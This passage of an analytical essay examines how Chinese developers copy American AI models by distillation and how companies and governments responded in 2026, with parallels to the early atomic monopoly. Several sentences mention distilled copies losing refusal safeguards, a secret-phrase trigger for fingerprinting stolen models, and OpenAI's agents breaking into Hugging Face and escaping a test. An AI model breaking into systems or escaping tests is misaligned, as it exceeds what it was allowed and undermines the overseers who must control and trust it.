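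Small student models perform much worse than their teacher. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for R1, the teacher, and four students, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. Size is the number of weights, in billions, that the model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | Competition maths (AIME) | Other maths problems (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
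| Largest student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A single test can make a copy look much closer to the original than it is. The smallest student looks like a fairly good copy on the MATH problems, but it does little better than guessing on the four-option multiple-choice science questions.

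Factual knowledge also transfers poorly. OpenAI distils its cheaper "mini" models from its own larger ones, and the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. A student model may also not learn to refuse dangerous requests, and Anthropic thought that illicit copies were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Skill at long tasks, such as writing and debugging a large program, may be the hardest thing to copy. A model gets much of this skill from reinforcement learning on its own attempts, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute, so a copier still has to build practice tasks and a reliable way to grade them. Choosing a teacher model is also tricky. Lambert reported that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and researchers have seen many cases where a teacher's answers made the student worse.

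### What the developers have counted

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models and improve their own. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

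The numbers have since grown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts from a report that Anthropic published in September. The counts cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
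| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Either the copying has grown greatly or Anthropic has become much better at detecting it. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the scale of the copying. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

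Anthropic competes with all these companies and also has a political interest. It wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, and it argued that people who don't know about the copying wrongly take China's fast progress as evidence that the limits don't work. But a company about to sell shares has little reason to advertise how easily rivals can copy its product. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well Anthropic could defend its lead against China.

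Other American developers have made similar reports. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. These companies have the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect their records, but similar reports from three competitors are better evidence than a report from one.

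The American government has made the strongest claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory that names six companies, describes distillation as the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it. It adds that the copiers need much less time and money to train a leading model. EconoTimes pointed out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much of China's progress is due to distillation.

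The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not replied to the state newspaper Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory by calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry defended distillation in general but didn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

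China has made the same accusation in return, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported in July. At least one American developer has used a Chinese model this way. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the technology investor Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines did the initial training of its Inkling model independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning it. Sequoia noted that this was lawful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models.

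### How much of China's progress is copying

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. Interconnects estimated that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. It also estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens at a similar stage in training its open Olmo 3 model.

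Lambert was judging the February figures. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as the article assumed, they contained at least 1.5 trillion tokens, 75 times as many as the Olmo 3 set. Some exchanges may have been much shorter, or come from staff using Claude for ordinary work. Even so, Alibaba was probably not short of data, though it is less clear what it could do with so much.

In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argued that distilled answers mostly give a model a good start, and that the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had shown in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also hire their own experts to write solutions. Beren trains models at the American developer Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, and so both knows the work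 and benefits from it. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?*, the investor Kevin Xu similarly predicts that losing access to the models they distil would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily, and would hurt small independent ones most.

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, which came out in July. Some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Lambert thought the timing made it unlikely that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Lambert also expected distillation to matter less over time, since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

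The sceptics make a good case that Chinese developers could manage without American outputs, but they don't show that those developers would be as fast. Beren described collecting solutions from people as expensive and slow, which is why Zyphra prefers to distil. The added expense and delay would matter to a company with a tenth of its rival's compute. Distillation probably saves Chinese companies a good deal of money and some months, while most of the skill needed to build the model is their own.

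On ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that a distilled model often has its teacher's mannerisms and that he hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. Such a test could show that a developer had copied, but not how good its model would have been without copying. If American developers succeed in blocking most distillation, how the gap changes over the following year should be better evidence of how much copying helped.

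### How far behind the copies are

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones is to take a new open-weight model and find how long ago a closed model first did as well. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this also roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index that combines the results of many tests.

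The leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the model has 3 trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of July's K3. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Kimi was on a par with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, so Moonshot took at most 52 days to match Fable 5.1.

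Measured this way, a gap grows by a day each day until another open-weight model improves on the last. Someone who compares models on the day of such a release will find a smaller gap than someone who checks a month later. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 against Kimi's 337. Dborin, a startup founder, had extrapolated the trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and predicted that the gap would close that day.

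The comparison also depends on which index is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites another index from the same testing company, on which Kimi scored 55 at launch. Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. On this index, Kimi was already ahead of the model it was said to trail.

Raschka's method can also make a gap look too short, because it compares the open model with the first closed model that matched *or exceeded* it. An open model that barely beats last year's best closed model will be compared with this year's, even if it is much worse than this year's. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, counting from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, DeepSeek V3 was the model that matched GPT-4o,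 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own combined index over several months. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) examines 17 benchmarks separately, nine with public questions and eight with private or partly private ones. For each score threshold, such as 50 percent or 55 percent, it measures the time from when a closed model passes the threshold to when an open-weight model does.

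| Estimate | What it covers | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers train their models on public questions, or on very similar ones. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies also pay more attention to benchmarks because they need the recognition. The gap in everyday work may therefore be larger than any of these figures. But the private tests may also exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can make a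 model perform worse.

The gap is not clearly closing. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average gap was three months, and its later one was four. Those figures predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been in July, when the gap was 95 days. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models at about six months and describes it as fairly constant for several years.

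Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, nearly three times as far as Kimi. This fits the idea that distillation helps Chinese developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic forbid American competitors to train on their models' outputs. The gap could also just mean that Amazon is not as good at building models as Moonshot.

### Whether a copier can draw level

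In a statement on Anthropic's website in July 2026, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but could not give it equal or better AI. This might be true because a copier can't question a model before its release, and must then collect the answers, train its own model and test it. By the time it has finished, the original developer may have a better model. MiniMax's one-day switch suggests that the copier can start collecting almost immediately, so most of the delay must come from training and testing.

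The claim is less certain for a company that does more than copy. Interconnects pointed out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and that much of Sonnet's strength came from training on Opus's outputs. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer improves it faster. Epoch AI agreed that only a developer's own discoveries could take it past the frontier, but added that catching up makes it easier to get ahead.

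Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 within two months of Fable's release around the start of September. The 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot took place between May and July, so they can't have included any from Fable 5.1. Moonshot may have distilled Fable 5.1 later, but otherwise it must have relied on older teacher models and its own work. Amodei is probably right that a copier that relies on distillation alone stays behind, but none of the leading Chinese companies does so.

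### What a thief gets that a distiller doesn't

Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy and can run it straight away, without training a student model as distillation requires. If the model is already on sale, stealing its weights may not be worth much more than distilling it. Banerjee doubted that stolen weights would have much resale value if anyone could download an open-weight model only a couple of months behind.

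A distiller can't reach an unreleased model. If the model makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, a developer that uses it privately for three months gets 15 months of ordinary research done before any distiller can query it. A thief could start using the same model on the first day, limited mainly by how many copies the thief's chips can run. Banerjee also thought that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal some of the developer's methods to anyone who asked.

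If the thief published the stolen model, its developer could recognise it. Banerjee suggested training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, so that the developer could test any suspicious copy. A government that had stolen a model would therefore probably keep it to itself, and the theft would not show up in comparisons like Raschka's. Even if released models are three months apart, the models two governments hold privately could be equally advanced or much further apart.

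Stealing the newest model can also save the follower the cost of developing the older ones. Suppose a developer uses GPT-6 to help build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to help build GPT-8. A follower that steals GPT-8 can use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the three earlier models. The saving depends on how fast costs rise. If every model costs the same, the leader pays for four models to reach GPT-9 and the follower pays for one, so the follower saves three-quarters. But if each model costs three times as much as the one before, the leader pays 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units and the follower pays 27, which saves only about a third.

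Copying a frontier model only brings the follower level with the leader. To build the next model first, the follower needs enough compute or better ideas, and most people who download an open-weight model have neither. Astral Codex Ten describes them as able to use a model but not improve on it. The time saved by copying matters most to a state like China, which has strong researchers and a fair amount of compute but would otherwise have spent years building the earlier models.

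### Whether a lead of months is worth having

Leads in some other technologies have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson gave the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Both depend on enormous investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. A lead in released AI models lasts between two and ten months, depending on who measures it and how. Leakage has shortened AI leads, but there is no sign that it will eliminate them.

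A lead of a few months can be enough for a company. According to another Interconnects article, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, even though open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. By then, the best closed models can usually do something more valuable. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5 at launch, so Anthropic's customers were apparently willing to pay much more for a slightly better model.

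Fast copying gives the leader a reason to hurry. Suppose a company earns an extra 10 a month while it alone has the best model, and copies take three months to arrive. If it releases one model and stops, it earns an extra 30 in total. If it releases a better model every three months, it earns an extra 10 a month for as long as it can keep going. Copying lowers the value of each model but not the reward for staying ahead. Without copying, the company could stop for a year and lose very little.

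Such a company would therefore lose less by pausing if copying were slower, and gain less by racing if copying were faster. A lag of a few months discourages restraint because it is long enough for the leader to profit but too short for it to pause without risking its lead. Gan's developers slowed down when everyone published immediately, but nothing in the record of model copying comes close to that. A leader that pauses might also slow the rivals who learn from it, though not by much if the sceptics are right about distillation.

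The value of a three-month lead to a government depends on how much can happen in that time. At the pace of recent years, three months is hardly enough to turn a better model into a military advantage, so the shrinking-prize argument looks sound. If AI made research five times as fast, three months would bring well over a year's progress at the earlier pace. Arbel and Tokson doubted that a lead would last even then. They expected diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to hold the leader back until its rivals' systems also began to improve themselves. But they accepted that exponential self-improvement could make a lead durable. A government that thinks this could happen still has a reason to race. The leader would probably keep such a model to itself, so its rivals could get it only by stealing the weights.

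## How developers and governments have responded to copying

American developers and officials have complained about Chinese copying since DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and they have mostly tried to stop it. Developers have made their models harder to copy and helped each other catch copiers, while the US government has threatened and restricted Chinese companies. If exposure to copying pushes rivals to coordinate, the Americans should by now have shown some interest in an agreement with the companies that copy them or with the Chinese government. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though apparently for other reasons.

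### Making models harder to copy

A developer's simplest defence is to ban the copier's accounts, but this hasn't worked very well. Anthropic bans the accounts it detects, yet it counted far more copying in the summer of 2026 than in February, though some of the increase may be due to better detection. Bans also miss copiers who buy saved answers from ordinary customers, because they leave no suspicious traffic for the developer to find. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thought direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that it is harder to catch someone who buys other people's conversations with a model.

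Developers can also reveal less. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A copier who sees only the answer and a summary has to fill in the missing steps, so each exchange is less useful to them. This also prevents honest customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

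Some developers restrict who may buy access. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the refusal to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from China or other excluded countries. It gave distillation as one reason. The new rule did not shut out resellers with fraudulent accounts.

The surest protection is to let almost nobody use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Before the May summit in Beijing, the news site Semafor cited a New York Times report that Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access to the model. Semafor thought such rivalry could imperil the two leaders' talks on AI safety. But Anthropic was mainly worried about hacking, so this case is weak evidence of how developers respond to copying.

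Developers lose sales and annoy customers by using these defences, which suggests that they see copying as a real loss. If the defences work, they remove any reason copying gave developers to want an agreement.

### Cooperation among the victims

When one developer bans a network of resellers, the network can move to another developer's models, so developers catch more copiers if they tell each other what to look for. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about threats to their models and weaknesses in them, and American developers now share information about distillation through the forum.

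Sharing the details of fraudulent accounts is an easy way for developers to cooperate, because the developer that shares them loses nothing and its competitors may catch a copier they would have missed. Agreeing to slow development is much harder, because each developer gives up sales and has to trust the others to do the same. Competition law is also a bigger obstacle, since rival companies that jointly limit how fast they improve their products look much like a cartel.

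Some of the same companies are now trying to cooperate on safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three companies were considering setting up a body that would regulate its own members, modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) adds that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

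OpenAI announced the plan amid rising fears about the dangers of AI. Although all three companies had reported distillation attacks, copying does not seem to have brought them together, since safety standards would do little to stop a copier. Working together against copiers may still have made the plan easier, because the companies had already found a way to exchange confidential information. At best, the plan would help American developers restrain one another, and they still cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down much.

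### Action against the copiers

Before the May summit, the White House's science office issued a memorandum on what it called adversarial distillation. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cited it as an example of continuing American pressure for tighter chip controls. The threats became more specific over the summer, when Semafor reported that the US government had accused a Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's models and warned that it might respond with sanctions and blacklisting. The government was also investigating how Chinese AI companies obtained advanced chips.

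On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to AsiaOne, the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Restricting chips makes sense as a response to copying, since developers who copy models still need chips. But copying can't have caused the original controls, because the United States imposed the main ones in 2022, when few people worried about Chinese models. Copying gave people who already wanted tighter controls another argument for them.

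Some American politicians also want to limit who uses Chinese models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead.

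This would make the exposure less mutual, because it would reduce what some American companies get out of Chinese models but do nothing to stop Chinese companies from copying American ones.

In September, China warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Semafor cited a Financial Times report that Beijing was considering technology restrictions and curbs on Western companies buying Chinese ones. Decode39, an Italian news site, said the Chinese government might also restrict China's most advanced companies. Decode39 interpreted the American accusations partly as signalling. If that is right, they are a poor guide to how much harm the US government thinks copying does.

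US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. The Fudan commentary blamed American conditions, including a requirement that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. Whichever explanation is right, a country that buys fewer American chips has less to lose if the United States stops selling them, so threatening to stop sales becomes less useful in negotiations.

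### What Washington and Beijing discussed

AI played a small part in the May summit. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed AI among the critical issues the leaders touched on only lightly. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang described the meeting as almost unfruitful on science and technology. In July, American officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation but got no concrete commitments.

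The September talks were more ambitious. Bessent said beforehand that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks, and that he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On 20 September he proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a communication channel rather than a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, had reported that the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask developers in both countries to share information about threats.

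The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue China has most consistently wanted to reopen. If the United States had felt it had to negotiate because it couldn't protect its advances, it would probably have offered more.

Trump and Xi approved the incident channel in Washington a few days later, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, Xi also suggested that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid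 AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. CBS News reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders then met for about an hour in Shenzhen and reached an understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect this understanding. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were using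 to break into computer systems.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December. The consultant George Chen suggested that both sides might prefer to make progress on farm trade first, because it is much easier than AI or chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Distillation does not appear in either government's description of the September agreement or in Bessent's account of the November one. Officials may have discussed it privately, since a conversation about open and closed models could easily turn to copying. But in the public record, it appears only as a grievance, in the July complaint and the September advisory. No official on either side seems to have argued that the two countries should agree to slow down because neither can prevent its models from being copied.

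### The Paris Call

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

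Google has reported distillation attacks too but did not sign, so the signatories don't closely match the victims. The promises also require little, so even a company that expected to keep its lead could sign.

### What prompted the talks

The dispute over copying and the fear of AI itself both grew during 2026, so it is hard to tell which led to the talks.

| 2026 | Copying and chips | Fears about AI itself | Talks between the United States and China |
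|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of copying | – | – |
| April | The White House accuses Chinese actors of copying | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview | – |
| May | – | – | Beijing summit, with little on AI |
| July | The US government accuses Moonshot of copying | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | American officials complain about distillation |
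| September | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies | Amodei and others call for pacing | Washington summit sets up the dialogue and incident channel |
| November | The United States tightens chip restrictions | – | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions |

By May, American developers had been complaining about copying for more than a year and the White House had taken up the complaint, but AI still got little attention at the summit. In September it was at the top of the agenda. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes the change to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. The main event in between was the break-in at Hugging Face, which Amodei gave as a reason for pacing.

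The timing isn't conclusive, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July too, and a strong Chinese model might also have made American officials keener to talk. The agreement's terms are better evidence. A channel for reporting incidents, an exchange of testing methods and a rule about humans in military decisions would all help prevent accidents, but none of them limits how fast either country may develop AI or what it may copy. If theft had driven the two sides together, the agreement would presumably have addressed either copying or the pace of development.

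Outside supporters of cooperation also base their case on the risk of accidents. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposed that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and slow or pause specified work when these appear. Wagman argued that neither government gains from losing control of its AI, but that each will hold back only if it is confident the other is doing the same. In their dialogue so far, the two countries have not agreed on any such warning signs or on a way to check compliance.

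University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, proposes that the two countries cooperate more narrowly, on containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Zhang and Du think both countries want this and can do it without slowing down or sharing their best models. But they note that anyone who reports a failure bears the burden and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Theft makes this problem worse, because an American developer that reports how its agents escaped a test tells China something about its defences, and it may hesitate to do so if Chinese companies are already copying its models.

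In November 2024, before most of the copying became known and two months before DeepSeek released R1, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding. They agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action, but it looks more like a continuation of that agreement than a response to distillation.

### Whether copying reduced spending

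If copying made being ahead less valuable, developers might spend less on training their best models. Some investors briefly seemed to expect lower spending in January 2025, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek released R1. They were probably reacting more to how cheaply DeepSeek had trained its models than to the possibility that it had copied OpenAI's.

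The companies kept investing. Within two weeks, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors it planned to spend about $75 billion on data centres and other investments in 2025, and Amazon said it planned to spend about $100 billion. Both figures were well above the companies' 2024 spending. OpenAI raised $40 billion that spring. American developers have since reported much more copying but have continued to train new models.

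Total investment is only a rough guide to spending on training, because companies also use data centres to serve customers. Companies might also have spent more if nobody had copied them. Still, there is no public sign that a leading American developer has cut its training budget because of copying. This is what one would expect if companies earn most of their money before copies appear.

The US government's behaviour is more of a problem for the shrinking-prize argument, which ought to work better for states. Curi and Caputo reported that the Trump administration flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down because of the race with China. Even after approving the incident channel, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails that might endanger American leadership. A government that thought copying had made the lead worthless would have less reason to protect it. But the United States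 is still some months ahead despite distillation, and no foreign state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading model's weights. The administration has therefore not yet had to decide how to respond to a rival that can copy leading models in full.

### A narrow gap as a reason to talk

So far, copying has mostly led to blocs and barriers, which is roughly what people who think theft makes agreements harder would have predicted.

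Copying may still have helped bring about the talks, because distillation helped Chinese developers keep up. Berkowitz saw the September agreement as an acknowledgement that China is serious competition, even though Trump had said that beating China mattered most. Bessent described the two countries as the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" and wanted more transparency between them. If Chinese models were years behind, they would be less likely to cause an incident that Washington needed to hear about urgently.

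On this account, the United States negotiates because Chinese models have become dangerous enough to worry about, not because winning is worth less. It would want to know about an accident in China even if American models were perfectly secure. The narrow gap also makes Washington less willing to slow down, so it can lead to talks about accidents while the race continues, which is roughly what happened in the autumn of 2026.

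Copying could lead to an agreement more directly if the two governments bargained over the copying itself. They did something similar in 2015, when they reached an agreement on trade secrets after the United States threatened sanctions shortly before Xi visited Washington. In a similar deal in 2026, China might have shut down the resellers and their fraudulent accounts in return for easier access to chips. Chinese regulators said in July that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft, but Greer kept chips out of the September talks.

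## What atomic, biological and missile history shows

Earlier weapons offer some evidence of how a government behaves after a rival steals a leading AI model, which the record of AI diplomacy can't yet show. At least three times in the twentieth century, the United States had to decide what to do about an advanced weapon of its own that rivals might copy: the atomic bomb, biological weapons, and missiles that carry several warheads. If the shrinking-prize argument is right, American leaders should have held back when they expected to lose their lead and pressed on when they expected to keep it.

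### How long the atomic monopoly would last

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Before the first test, some scientists in the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, warned that the monopoly would be short. A committee under the physicist James Franck wrote in the *Franck Report* (1945) that Soviet physicists could retrace the American work within a few years, however well the Americans hid it. The committee also doubted that the United States could control the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and would probably find some of its own. It guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

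Franck's committee hoped for an international agreement, and thought one would be easier to reach if the bomb was demonstrated on a desert or a barren island than if it was dropped on Japan without warning. But if an agreement was unlikely, the committee saw good reason to delay revealing the bomb. Rivals would then have to start work without knowing that such a weapon was possible, and the American lead would grow. OpenAI gave its rivals the same sort of knowledge when it released o1, by showing that such a model was possible. A short lead could therefore be a reason either to negotiate or to keep the secret longer, depending on what the committee expected of the Soviets.

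After Japan's surrender, Secretary of War Henry Stimson argued for negotiating with the Soviets over the atomic bomb. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that it mattered much less whether the Soviets got the bomb in four years or twenty than whether they were cooperative partners when they did. He suggested offering to stop making and improving bombs, and to lock away the existing ones, if the Soviets and the British would do the same. He accepted that this might help the Soviets build a bomb a little sooner. But if the Americans kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected the Soviets to hurry anyway and to be harder to deal with later.

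Stimson had also dropped the idea of making Soviet political reform a condition of sharing the bomb, because he thought the Soviets would resent the demand. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would set a similar condition for China.

Other officials agreed with Stimson. His deputy and successor, Robert Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, thought it fairly certain that the monopoly would end within twenty years, and wanted American policy to take this into account. Dean Acheson, in a memorandum among the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, called secrecy futile and dangerous. As the shrinking-prize argument predicts, these men wanted restraint partly because the United States could not keep its lead. But they reasoned that the Soviets would be dangerous once they had the bomb, so the United States should seek their cooperation first. They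 did not think that the prospect of a Soviet bomb made the American one worth less.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer monopoly. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces his estimates through the autumn of 1945. In September, Groves thought the Soviets would need seven to ten years in normal peacetime conditions. By November, he told the Senate they would need 15 to 20. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry and had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Most other forecasters did not know about this control, so they could not point out that he was relying on it too heavily.

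Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, which were less accurate. Scientists such as Hans Bethe guessed five years. Groves apparently left Soviet spying out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster.

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Groves was directly responsible for President Truman's belief in early 1946 that the American atomic monopoly would last a long time. Scientists who disagreed could not argue their case properly, because secrecy rules kept them from comparing what they knew. Truman came to think the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks. By then, Soviet spies had already obtained the design. The United States was vulnerable to theft, but this could hardly restrain it while its president believed its lead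 was secure.

Some people who expected the American nuclear monopoly to end wanted to use the bomb while they could. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured force to keep the Soviets from getting atomic weapons, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. Most Americans were tired of war, and Zaidi and Dafoe add that overconfidence about the American lead may have made the hawks less eager to attack. They think credible information about Soviet progress could have prompted an attack.

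### Why the plans for atomic control failed

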